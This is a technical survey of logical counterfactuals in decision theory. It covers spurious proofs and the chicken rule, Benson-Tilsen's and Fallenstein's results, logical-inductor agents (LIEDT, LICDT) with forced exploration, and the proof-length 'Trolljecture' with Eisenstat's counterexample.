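Let U() return 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and suppose that step 1 finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. A proof must state its theorem, which mentions U(), so L is probably larger than the length of U()'s code. In a universe this simple, 10^L is more than long enough for the genuine proof that action 2 yields 10. Together, the two proofs give a short proof that the agent does not take action 2. Step 2 finds this proof and the agent takes action 2, so PA has proved a falsehood. This is impossible because PA is sound, so step 1 finds only genuine proofs.

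A commenter asked whether a limit of L + 1 would work as well. It would stop any spurious proof that works by first refuting the action, and Slepnev agreed that it should be fine in practice. The much larger limit makes it easier to prove things about the agent. It also ensures that any rival claim about an action's payoff has a far longer proof than the one the agent accepted, so the outcome does not depend on a small difference in length.

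The guarantee fails if the genuine proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. Slepnev suspected that such a problem exists for this agent but had not found one. A search might start from the universe in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which lengthens the genuine proof with a computation that the spurious proof can omit. The guarantee may also fail if U() is rewritten as a different program that returns the same value. Slepnev accepts this, because two universes can return the same payoff and still pose different decision problems.

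Being hard to predict hurts the agent when someone else needs to predict it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent and fills the second box only if it finds a short proof that the agent will take one box. A commenter pointed out that a proof short enough for the predictor to find is also short enough for the agent to find in step 2. The agent would then find that PA refutes taking both boxes, so it would take both. So no such proof exists, and the box stays empty. Slepnev replied that a predictor with a stronger theory might have a short proof where the agent's theory has only long ones, but agreed that this agent fails the problem anyway.

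### A change to the agent, not to the meaning of "would"

The chicken rule changes the agent so that PA can prove less about it, which makes the implications the agent relies on informative. The definition of a logical counterfactual stays the same, since an agent that follows the rule still treats "if I took action a, I would get u" as a provable implication. The rule therefore doesn't help with agents that lack it in their code. For example, PA still proves that the agent that always outputs Low does not output Med or High, and adding the rule to that agent would only tell us about a different agent.

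Nesov at first hoped that the chicken rule would offer a general method for constructing counterfactual worlds, since it forces the agent's theory to give consistent consequences for every action. In a follow-up comment, Nesov was less impressed, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the theory cannot analyse would have the same effect. But that requires finding every place where the universe depends on the agent, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the original problem. An agent with the chicken rule avoids this search by making itself impossible to analyse, which affects all its copies at once. Nesov could not see how an outsider would do the same for an agent that lacks the rule.

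Benson-Tilsen worries instead that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

Unattractive as the rule is, Benson-Tilsen proves that a certain class of agents cannot do without it. The universe has finitely many actions, and each action i has a real payoff uᵢ. He makes two assumptions about it:

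- The universe is *behavioural*, meaning that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes.
- The universe is *transparent*, meaning that PA proves the correct implication "A() = i → U() = uᵢ" for every action.

For each action, the agent has a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. It goes down each list, asking an oracle whether PA proves that the action implies that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action. The agents in the class differ only in how they order their lists, and PA can prove facts about that order.

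Let fᵢ be the first payoff on the list for action i. The agent can record only fᵢ or the correct payoff, uᵢ. If PA proves that action i implies a wrong payoff, it proves two incompatible payoffs for the action, since it also proves the correct one. It therefore proves that the agent doesn't take action i, and so that the action implies every payoff. The agent then records fᵢ.

This lets us say exactly when a spurious proof rules out an action. Say action k *dominates* action i if both uₖ and fₖ beat fᵢ, with ties going to the higher-numbered action. Suppose k dominates i. If PA refutes action i, the agent records fᵢ for i and either uₖ or fₖ for k. Both beat fᵢ, so the agent does not take i. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA refutes action i, the agent does not take i". By Löb's theorem, PA refutes action i, and the agent never takes it, however good its real payoff is.

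**Theorem.** The agent takes the action with the highest real payoff among those that no other action dominates.

(Benson-Tilsen states this as the agent taking the unique "safe" action, which comes to the same thing.)

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose that the list for taking 5 begins with 5 and the list for taking 10 begins with 0. Taking 5 dominates taking 10, so the agent takes 5. If both lists begin with 0, the agent takes whichever amount its tie-breaking rule favours. If both lists begin with 10, taking 5 does not dominate taking 10, and the agent takes 10 under either tie-breaking rule.

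So an agent that knows only the actions and the possible payoffs can guarantee the best result only by starting every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a fictitious payoff higher than any real one. Suppose the lowest fᵢ is smaller than some possible payoff y. If another action really yields y, it dominates i, and the agent will never take i, even if i would yield far more than y. This argument assumes that payoffs can be arbitrarily large. With a finite set of payoffs there is one harmless exception, since the list for the action that wins every tie can start with the second-highest payoff.

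Starting with a fictitious payoff amounts to playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would record the fictitious payoff for that action and then take an action with this recorded payoff. PA would then have proved that the action taken yields an impossible payoff, which can't happen because PA is sound. So PA rules out none of the actions, and the agent records only real payoffs.

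"The only way" means the only way to order the lists. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose theory can't establish their search order, agents with limited computing time, or agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. It also doesn't cover universes where chance plays a part, where PA cannot prove the correct payoffs, or where the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision. Benson-Tilsen claims only "some small evidence" that an agent has to limit its self-knowledge if it knows every consequence of its beliefs.

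He expects a similar problem for an agent that uses probabilities, because it may have to condition on an action it assigns probability zero. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any such action immediately. In one framework for assigning probabilities to theories, this might only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal. Forced exploration, where the agent takes each action with a small fixed frequency, keeps the probability well above an infinitesimal.

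### Fallenstein's counterexample

The chicken rule ensures that the agent takes each action in some model of PA, but it doesn't ensure that this model resembles the real world. Fallenstein constructed a problem in which the difference costs the agent money. There are two actions. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. If a₁ and a₂ stand for "the agent takes action 1" and "the agent takes action 2", the payoffs are:

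- U() = 10 ↔ a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- U() = 5 ↔ a₂
- U() = 0 ↔ a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

The penalty seems impossible to incur. PA is sound, so if it proves that the agent does not take action 1, the agent does not take it. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10, but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5 when it searches for proofs in PA.

The proof uses Löb's theorem. Let A₁ be the sentence "modal UDT takes action 1 on this problem", and let C be the sentence A₁ → □¬A₁, which means "if it takes action 1, PA proves that it does not". The first four steps show that PA proves □C → C.

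1. Suppose that PA proves C. By the payoff rule, PA then proves that action 1 yields 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. It looks for proofs of a payoff of 10, then 5, then 0, and stops at the first success. PA proves that action 2 yields 5, so the search never gets as far as 0. The agent can have taken action 1 only because PA proves that action 1 yields 10 or that it yields 5.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for action 1, which means that it proves ¬A₁.
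4. So if PA proves C and the agent takes action 1, PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. This is □C → C, and the reasoning uses only facts that PA can verify.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. It follows that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".
6. If the agent really took action 1, C would imply that PA proves that it does not. This would make PA unsound, so the agent takes action 2.

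Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but its search for the best payoff has the same effect here. PA therefore does not refute action 1, and there are models of PA in which the agent takes it. By step 5, each of those models contains a "proof" that the agent does not take action 1, so the payoff there is 0. In the real world there is no such proof. If we keep that fact fixed and suppose the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 10. The provable-implication account does not keep that fact fixed, because to prove that anything is unprovable, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

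In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, the models in which the agent takes the 5 dollars are just as strange, but they do no harm because U() only returns what A() returns, whatever PA "proves". They cause trouble when the payoff depends on provability, as it might with a predictor that searches for proofs about the agent. The payoff in the later Troll Bridge problem also depends on what the agent's theory can prove.

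Every agent has an evil problem on which it does badly, so a single failure may not seem serious. An agent can also avoid this failure by searching for proofs in PA+1, a stronger theory that has the consistency of PA as an axiom. If PA refuted action 1 for this agent, the agent would find a proof that action 1 yields 10 and take action 1. PA can verify this, so the refutation would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that PA does not refute action 1 and that action 1 yields 10. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10. But if the payoff rule refers to proofs in PA+1 instead, the original argument applies to this agent too.

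The example is more damaging than an evil problem because of the verdict on the untaken action. The provable-implication account gives the correct verdict on the evil problem, and it at least reveals an ambiguity in the problem about PA's consistency. Here it gives a definite answer for both actions. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 5, and it refutes neither action, so the problem is fully informative. By the account's own standard, modal UDT has chosen optimally, and nothing in the definition indicates that the answer for action 1 might be wrong.

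The answer is a poor guide to choice because the payoff for actually taking action 1 is 10. One could defend it with a coherent reading of "if the agent took action 1", in which this particular agent would do so only if something had gone wrong with PA, so the penalty belongs in the counterfactual.

### Leong's objections

Leong argues in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* that a spurious counterfactual can be proved without first proving which action the agent will take. Suppose an agent facing the 5-and-10 problem pictures the number it is about to choose just before choosing it, and at no other time. It in fact takes 5. Someone uses scans of its brain to prove that it will picture 5, without first proving what it will choose. They also prove that if it chooses 10, it will have pictured 10. If it chooses 10, then, it pictures both numbers, which contradicts the setup, so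 any payoff for choosing 10 can be proved. Leong's second case replaces the mental picture with a perfect predictor. Someone can prove from the scans and the details of the predictor that the predictor will predict 5, and choosing 10 would imply that it predicts 10.

A commenter asked why the agent would picture both numbers. To the commenter, it seemed more natural to imagine two possible worlds, one in which the agent pictures and chooses 5 and one in which it pictures and chooses 10. Leong replied that the case concerns an agent that takes 5 and considers taking 10 instead. The commenter thought this sounded like a mental quirk rather than anything fundamental.

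A stronger reply is available if the agent has a provability oracle. Suppose PA proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10. Then PA proves that the agent does not choose 10. The chicken rule applies however indirect the proof is, so the agent would choose 10, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove both statements about the picture. The same argument applies to the prediction. A bounded agent is similarly protected if the combined proof is within the length it checks.

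The objection is stronger when an outside observer reasons about the agent. The chicken rule covers only the agent's own theory, so an observer who adds the brain scans as extra axioms may be able to refute "A() = 10" when the agent cannot. If so, every claim about what would have followed from taking 10 is vacuously true for that observer. Leong also objects more broadly that the rule is a "hack", because it removes one contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual.

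## Counterfactuals as conditional expectations of a logical inductor

Modal UDT and the agents with a chicken rule need a proof that an action leads to a definite payoff. Often the agent can't find such a proof, or the payoff depends on chance, so the agent has to rely on what usually follows the action. The conditional expectation account defines the counterfactual value of an action as the expected payoff conditional on the sentence that the agent takes that action.

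To use this account, an agent needs probabilities for sentences about its own program. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide useful ones, because it assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, however long the proof. So an action that the agent provably doesn't take has probability 0 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient in this way, called a logical inductor, whose probabilities are prices in a market.

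### Prices for logical sentences

A share of a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market sets a price for every sentence, and a price of 30 cents counts as a probability of 30 per cent. A theorem prover also publishes more consequences of a theory such as PA each day.

A trader is a program that takes the prices so far and outputs how many shares to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Continuity is required because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A share of that sentence is worth a dollar if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, the market would have no price at which to settle. A trader whose orders change continuously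 from buying at low prices to selling at high ones makes no trade at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

Some shares never pay out because the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

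A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one for any theorem prover. Roughly, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, and each day it searches for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. It is far too slow for practical use, and they present it as a theoretical ideal.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time. The limits are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a limit of 1, refutable sentences have a limit of 0, and if the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the limit for "one or the other" is the sum of their limits.

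Any sentence that the theory leaves open gets a limit strictly between 0 and 1, a property called non-dogmatism. If the price of an open sentence sank to 0, a trader could buy one share once the price fell below 50 cents, another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total on an unlimited number of shares. Because the theory never refutes the sentence, there is always an assignment in which each share is worth a dollar, so the trader exploits the market. A similar argument shows that the limit is below 1.

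The limiting prices amount to a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of PA, so when the antecedent is open, one can average the payoff over the extensions in which it holds. The provable-implication account has no such weighting and treats all the models of PA in which the agent takes an action equally. But the antecedents that matter for decisions are usually refutable, like "A() = 5" when A() returns 10. Their prices go to 0, so the conditional expectation in the limit is again 0/0, and the logical-inductor account has to rely on prices from before the refutation.

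Given a sequence of theorems that are easy to write down but slow to prove, a logical inductor learns to price the nth theorem close to a dollar by day n, possibly long before the prover reaches it. If a sequence looks random to every efficient trader, the inductor learns how often its sentences are true. For example, it prices "this digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents when the digit is too hard to compute in time. Both results concern long sequences of similar sentences, so work on this account usually considers a series of similar decisions. The nth decision has an agent program Aₙ, which consults the prices of day n, and a payoff Uₙ.

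### The ratio formula

The counterfactual value of action a in the nth decision is

Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a] = Eₙ[Uₙ × 1(Aₙ = a)] / Pₙ(Aₙ = a)

Pₙ is the price on day n, and Eₙ is the expected value calculated from that day's prices. The term 1(Aₙ = a) is 1 if the agent takes action a and 0 otherwise, so the numerator is the expected payoff when the payoff from every other action is counted as zero. Suppose "the agent takes 10" costs 20 cents, "the agent takes 10 and gets $10" costs 18 cents, and the only other possible payoff from taking 10 is zero. The numerator is 0.18 × $10 = $1.80, and dividing by 0.20 gives a conditional expectation of $9.

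Early prices can be so incoherent that the ratio is not a valid probability. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a case in which "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, which would make φ 1,200 per cent likely given ψ. They cap conditional probabilities at 1, and also set them to 1 when the condition has price 0. They say the principle that anything follows from a contradiction might justify this convention, but they adopt it mainly because it simplifies their theorems.

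One of those theorems says that if you condition all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence ψ, the result is a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. If ψ is open, its conditional prices therefore have all the good properties above. If the theory refutes ψ, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and the theorem becomes trivial. Once the prover has published enough to expose the contradiction, no assignment of truth values is left under which a trader's holdings could grow. Any prices at all then satisfy the criterion, so the theorem puts no constraint on prices conditional on a refutable antecedent. (Counterfactual induction, a later variant, tries to constrain them.)

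*Logical Induction* includes giving reasonable answers to counterpossible questions in its list of things a good reasoner should do. For example, mathematicians asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false say that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, not that everything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues claim that their algorithm meets the first twelve items on the list, but this item is the sixteenth, and they call the case for it "interesting but unclear".

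Traders can correct conditional prices by betting on them. To bet that an action pays less than the market expects, a trader sells shares of "the agent takes the action and gets the payoff" and buys a smaller number of shares of "the agent takes the action". The trader can choose the numbers so that the two trades cost nothing overall. If the agent does something else, both kinds of share are worthless and nobody wins or loses.

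If the agent keeps taking the action in at least some fixed share ε of its decisions, a trader who bets against a persistent error of size δ in the conditional price earns roughly ε × δ per decision. If the results come in soon enough for the trader to reuse its money, its profit would grow without limit, so the error can't persist. If the agent stops taking the action, the bets stop paying and the guarantee no longer holds.

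### A forecast that prevents its own test

Garrabrant gives an example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. An agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly. Each time, it takes 5 if its expected payoff conditional on taking 5 is higher than that conditional on taking 10, and otherwise it takes 10. With at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up taking 5 every time instead of learning to take 10.

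We can build this inductor by giving one trader most of the money at the start. The trader spends it on conditional bets that keep the expected payoff of taking 5 near $5 and the expected payoff of taking 10 near zero. Suppose that on some day "the agent takes 10" costs 10 cents, and the rich trader has pushed the price of "the agent takes 10 and gets $10" down to 0.1 cents. The ratio of the second price to the first is 0.01, so the expected payoff conditional on taking 10 is 10 cents.

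For each contract, the rich trader sells one share of "takes 10 and gets $10" for 0.1 cents and spends the 0.1 cents on a hundredth of a share of "takes 10". A rival who knows that taking 10 pays $10 makes the opposite trade. Their gains and losses per contract are:

| What happens | Rich trader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent takes 10 and gets $10 | −99 cents | +99 cents |
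| The agent takes 10 and gets nothing | +1 cent | −1 cent |

The agent compares $5 with 10 cents and takes the $5, so everyone breaks even. The rich trader gets all its money back and can do the same at the next decision. The rival is right about what taking the $10 would pay, but it never earns anything from this, so it never has enough money to move the price. In this example the rich trader needs 99 cents in reserve for every cent its rivals can risk, which the criterion permits because it allows any starting distribution of wealth.

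The rich trader's bets about taking 5 are accurate, and its bets about taking 10 are never settled. As with a spurious proof, the forecast avoids refutation only because the agent acts on it.

One commenter on the post pointed out that proof-based agents with an oracle handle the 5-and-10 problem even without a chicken rule, and suggested that the approximation causes the trouble. Another agreed that proofs would rescue this example. If the inductor gave everything already proved a price of exactly $1 and kept its prices consistent with propositional logic, its prices would reflect that taking 10 pays $10. But the second commenter added that the example is only an illustration, since logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent can't find such proofs in time and must generalise from experience.

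The construction is also a worst case, so it shows that the criterion permits a bad outcome, not that a typical inductor would produce it. A commenter also suggested adding traders who bet that each action has at least probability ε, so that the rich trader would lose its money. That doesn't work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10, and a belief that it might is not enough.

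### Forced exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try every action from time to time. Before comparing payoffs, Garrabrant's modified agent takes 5 if "I take 5" is priced below ε, and takes 10 if "I take 10" is priced below ε.

Suppose the agent would otherwise prefer 5. If the price of "I take 10" stayed below ε, the agent would take 10 every time and traders could buy shares worth a dollar for almost nothing. If the price stayed above ε, the agent would never take 10 and traders could profit by selling. So the price stays close to ε, and the agent takes 10 in about a fraction ε of its decisions, in a pattern no efficient trader can predict. If ε is 1 per cent, it takes 10 about 100 times in 10,000 decisions. The rich trader loses about $99 over those decisions for each contract it keeps open, with no gains to offset the loss. Eventually it runs out of money, and the agent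 learns to take 10 in all but a fraction ε of its decisions.

Forced exploration is a probabilistic analogue of the chicken rule. But an agent with a provability oracle and a sound theory never has to act on the chicken rule, whereas an exploring agent eventually takes every action, including any catastrophic ones. Letting the exploration rate fall slowly towards zero would reduce the average loss from exploring, but a single trial could still be disastrous.

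Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it expects the best outcome from it or because the exploration rule requires it. The results may differ, for example because other agents may be able to predict the first kind of action but not the second. This can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy the agent's move, if both start out cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't predict this and cooperates anyway, so defection looks better. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to predict this and defects too. Both end up worse off, but the agent never learns this from exploring, because each exploratory move really was unrelated to the opponent's.

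So exploration gives the agent accurate conditional expectations about unpredictable actions. These may not be the right counterfactuals for a predictable choice, and the standard agents built on logical inductors illustrate different reasons for doubt.

### LIEDT and Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory rates an action by the payoff an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. LIEDT (logical inductor evidential decision theory) computes this expectation with the ratio formula. LICDT, the causal version, rates an action by the expected payoff conditional on taking it *while exploring*. Random exploration is meant to break any correlation between the action and its causes, as randomization does in a controlled experiment.

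Both agents decide when to explore using a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below ε. When it is true, they explore by taking the action they least expect. With k actions, they try each one in at least a fraction ε/k of their decisions.

Evidential decision theorists usually take one box in Newcomb's problem, since doing so is good evidence that the second box is full. LIEDT takes both boxes if the predictor is no better informed than the agent. Let p be the price that the agent's inductor assigns to "I take one box", and let the predictor use the same price. The payoff is 10p, minus 1 if the agent takes one box.

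1. Exploration ensures that the agent keeps taking each action sometimes, so both conditional expectations are well defined and become accurate.
2. A logical inductor learns to know its own current prices. It therefore treats p as a known number.
3. Finding out which action the agent takes does not change p. The expected payoff approaches 10p − 1 for one box and 10p for two.
4. Taking both boxes looks better by 1 whatever p is, so LIEDT takes both except when exploring. The price p falls to the rate at which it explores into one-boxing, and the agent earns almost nothing.

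An agent that reliably took one box would make p almost 1 and earn about 9 each time. Garrabrant gives a version with a larger gap. The agent gets 5 or 10 for its action, plus 100 times the probability that its inductor assigns to it taking 5. The agent explores 1 per cent of the time and otherwise converges to taking 10, which earns it about 11 per decision on average. It would average about 104 if it always took 5 when not exploring.

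Causal decision theorists would agree with taking both boxes, but LIEDT was meant to be evidential. It takes both because it already knows its general policy, and this knowledge screens off the evidence that its action would otherwise give about the prediction. The action gives evidence only if the predictor knows more than the inductor. If the predictor is always right, the payoff is 9 for one box and 0 for two, and both LIEDT and LICDT take one box.

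The result extends beyond logical inductors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a reinforcement learning agent that learns the values of its actions can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box fails this test when the predictor knows only the policy, because an agent known to take one box would get 10 by taking both and 9 by taking one.

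### LICDT and XOR Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, a disaster strikes at random in 1 per cent of rounds and costs the agent 2. A researcher can predict both the disaster and the agent's behaviour, and may send the agent a letter asking for a payment of 1. The researcher sends it if either the disaster happens or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both ("XOR" means "exclusive or"). Paying does not prevent the disaster.

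An ordinary causal decision theorist refuses to pay for exactly that reason. LICDT pays:

1. It looks at the rounds in which it received a letter and explored.
2. When it explored by paying, there was no disaster, since otherwise the researcher would not have sent the letter. The payoff was −1.
3. When it explored by refusing, there was a disaster, and the payoff was −2.
4. It learns these values, and so it pays whenever a letter arrives.

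An agent with this policy gets a letter in the 99 per cent of rounds without a disaster and pays each time. Including the disasters, it loses an average of 1.01 per round. An agent that always refuses gets letters only when disaster strikes, and loses an average of 0.02 per round. LICDT goes wrong because the researcher predicts its exploratory actions as well as its deliberate ones. Among the rounds with a letter, the trials in which it pays are therefore exactly the ones without a disaster, so the trials are not controlled experiments.

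Demski, who analysed both agents, later found that the way the agent explores can reverse this result. Suppose that disasters are much rarer than exploration, and that the agent explores by doing the opposite of anything it is too sure of. If it paid often, nearly every letter would arrive in a round where it was going to pay. It would then become almost certain of paying when it saw a letter, so the exploration rule would make it refuse. On most rounds, therefore, the researcher finds that the agent would refuse and sends no letter, and the agent does well, but only because it keeps expecting to pay.

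The same rule costs the agent money in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. If the agent kept seeing the box full, it would become too sure that it would take only that box, and the rule would make it take both. So in the long run the predictor leaves the second box empty.

### When the two agents agree

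LIEDT and LICDT are more alike than you would expect from their names. When LIEDT settles on one action, it takes the others only while exploring, so its expectations for those actions match LICDT's. According to Demski, both agents take one box and pay the blackmailer when the prediction is perfect, and take two boxes and refuse to pay when it is fallible.

Demski proposes three conditions under which the agents should agree in general:

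- The agent knows its own policy, including the probabilities with which it takes each action.
- It treats anything that carries further information about its action as an effect of that action. A perfect predictor's earlier prediction counts as an effect in this sense.
- The environment responds in the same way to exploratory and deliberate actions.

The third condition justifies learning from trials, and the Prisoner's Dilemma above shows how it can fail. The other two explain why both agents differ from the academic theories they are named after. In Newcomb's problem, self-knowledge removes the evidence that an evidential theorist would use, and a causal theorist loses the reason to ignore the prediction when it is treated as an effect.

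Demski had no proof that the conditions suffice. He could prove agreement only in an easy case, where the payoff depends on the action alone and no two actions have the same payoff, so both agents learn the correct ranking by exploring. He also considered problems where the payoff depends continuously on only the action and the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gives to its actions. For these, he conjectured that if either agent can settle on a strategy with some logical inductor, the other can settle on it too, possibly with a different inductor. The inductors may need to differ because such a problem can have several stable outcomes, and the choice of inductor can determine which one an agent reaches.

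Agreement would not by itself make the shared answer correct, since both agents take both boxes against a weak predictor and pay a perfect blackmailer. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues for conditional expectations on different grounds, that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations will accept bets that lose money overall.

### The second obstacle: facts the agent already knows

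Exploration cannot help when the condition is something the agent has already learned is false. Garrabrant's second obstacle is an example. The agent sees a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, before choosing between 5 and 10, but a much more powerful predictor does not see it. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken 5 had the bit been 0.

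The best policy is to take 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when it is 0. If the predictor knows the policy, this earns 110 and 5 respectively, for an average of 57.5. A logical inductor agent that decides after seeing the bit almost always takes 10, whichever bit it sees, and averages about 10. If it sees a 1, nothing it does now changes what it would have done on seeing a 0. If it sees a 0, the bonus is no longer available and 10 is better than 5.

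Garrabrant argues that such cases are common. Someone who sometimes has a secret may benefit from being evasive even when they have nothing to hide, and poker players face the same problem with their bets. An agent that fails here would also want to change itself, because before seeing the bit it would prefer to commit to taking 5 if it sees a 0.

For ordinary uncertainty, such as a coin toss, a known solution is to use an updateless agent, which chooses a whole policy using the probabilities it had before seeing the bit. It is much less clear what this means when the bit is the output of a computation, because a logical inductor doesn't start from a prior over the results of computations and then update on what it proves. Its early prices are mostly uninformed, and its later prices already include the results.

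The post *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to use an inductor that starts out uncertain about which logical theory holds. According to the post, this confuses being updateless about the theory with being updateless about computations. The two differ because all consistent extensions of PA agree on what a halting program returns, so uncertainty about which extension holds doesn't allow for a different output.

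### Training counterfactuals directly

Benson-Tilsen proposed using a separate set of prices for each possible action, rather than deriving counterfactuals from the ratio formula. The prices for the actions the agent actually takes must together form a logical inductor. A trader who predicts the consequences of those actions well makes money. But the criterion still doesn't constrain the prices for actions the agent never takes, and Benson-Tilsen expects that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". He offers it as a natural baseline for better proposals.

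*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that doesn't assign expected payoffs to actions it doesn't take. The agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each pair a recommended action with a predicted reward. If a hypothesis's predictions keep exceeding the reward the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended action, and may dismiss it only if the rewards fall short of the predictions.

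In the repeated 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis recommends taking 10 and promises $10. An agent that expects $5 has to test it and finds that taking 10 does pay $10, so the agent can't settle on taking 5. A hypothesis that taking 10 yields nothing can't prevent this test, whereas the rich trader's bets can. The agent still has to explore, and the theory gains this robustness by giving up counterfactuals. Once the agent has settled on an action, the theory gives no estimate of what the others would have paid.

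## Proof length as a criterion and the counterexamples to it

When PA refutes an antecedent, it proves every implication with that antecedent, sensible or not, but the proofs may differ in length. Suppose that A() runs a long calculation and returns 10, and that U() returns whatever A() returns. "If A() = 5 then U() = 5" follows from the code of U() in a few lines. "If A() = 5 then U() = 0" is also provable, but the obvious proof relies only on the antecedent being false, so it has to trace the whole calculation to show that A() does not return 5.

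At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant proposed that this difference is a general guide:

**Conjecture.** If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but after many failed attempts to find a counterexample they began calling it the "Trolljecture". It gives only a sufficient condition, so a counterfactual could be legitimate without having a short proof. It also links proof length, a formal property, to the informal idea of a legitimate counterfactual, so even a flawless derivation refutes it only for people who agree about what would have happened.

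### Three undefined terms

Garrabrant deliberately left three terms undefined. Defining "legitimate counterfactual consequence" would solve many open problems in decision theory, so he gives examples instead. One concerns 3SAT, a problem about logical formulas. A quick method for solving 3SAT would give quick methods for every problem in NP, so "P equals NP" is a legitimate consequence of "3SAT can be solved quickly", and "P differs from NP" is not, whichever of the two is true. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one. A causal decision theorist would reject the second example, so the examples favour one side of an older dispute in decision theory.

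"Much shorter" could mean that if the first proof has length n, the second is longer than f(n) for some computable function f. But if the conjecture said only that some such f exists, no single pair of sentences could refute it, because one could always choose a faster-growing f. Garrabrant suggests reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until someone finds a counterexample.

The length of a proof also depends on the formal system, and he doesn't choose one. He wants to exclude counterexamples in which PA cannot prove φ → ¬ψ but a stronger theory proves it in a few lines, and that short proof is our only reason to think ψ is illegitimate.

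### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a problem on which the conjecture seems to fail, and wrote it up in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Both programs consult an oracle about PA:

```
U():  if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise return 0
      otherwise return 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
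      otherwise return 2
```

The agent uses a simplified version of modal UDT. Action 2 always yields 5, so an agent that can't prove that action 1 yields 10 has no reason to search further.

PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0, even though one would expect a payoff of 10 because PA is consistent. The proof, carried out in PA, starts by supposing that A() = 1.

1. By the code of A(), the search succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
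2. PA can check that proof and work out that the agent will find it. So PA also proves "A() = 1".
3. PA therefore proves "U() = 10".
4. By the code of U(), the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA is inconsistent.
6. By the code of U(), the payoff is 0.

The converse also holds. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so the search succeeds and the agent takes action 1. "A() = 1" is therefore equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which PA cannot refute. So PA does not prove "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because that and the implication just proved would together refute "A() = 1". In reality the search fails, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

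So φ → ψ has a proof and φ → ¬ψ has none, where φ is "A() = 1" and ψ is "U() = 0". The conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1, and the same reasoning implies that PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat thinks both conclusions are wrong. He allows that someone might give some weight to both 0 and 10, but it would still be surprising if the right account gave 0 with certainty. Fallenstein's problem, in which a payoff depends on whether PA refutes an action, is a second counterexample of the same kind.

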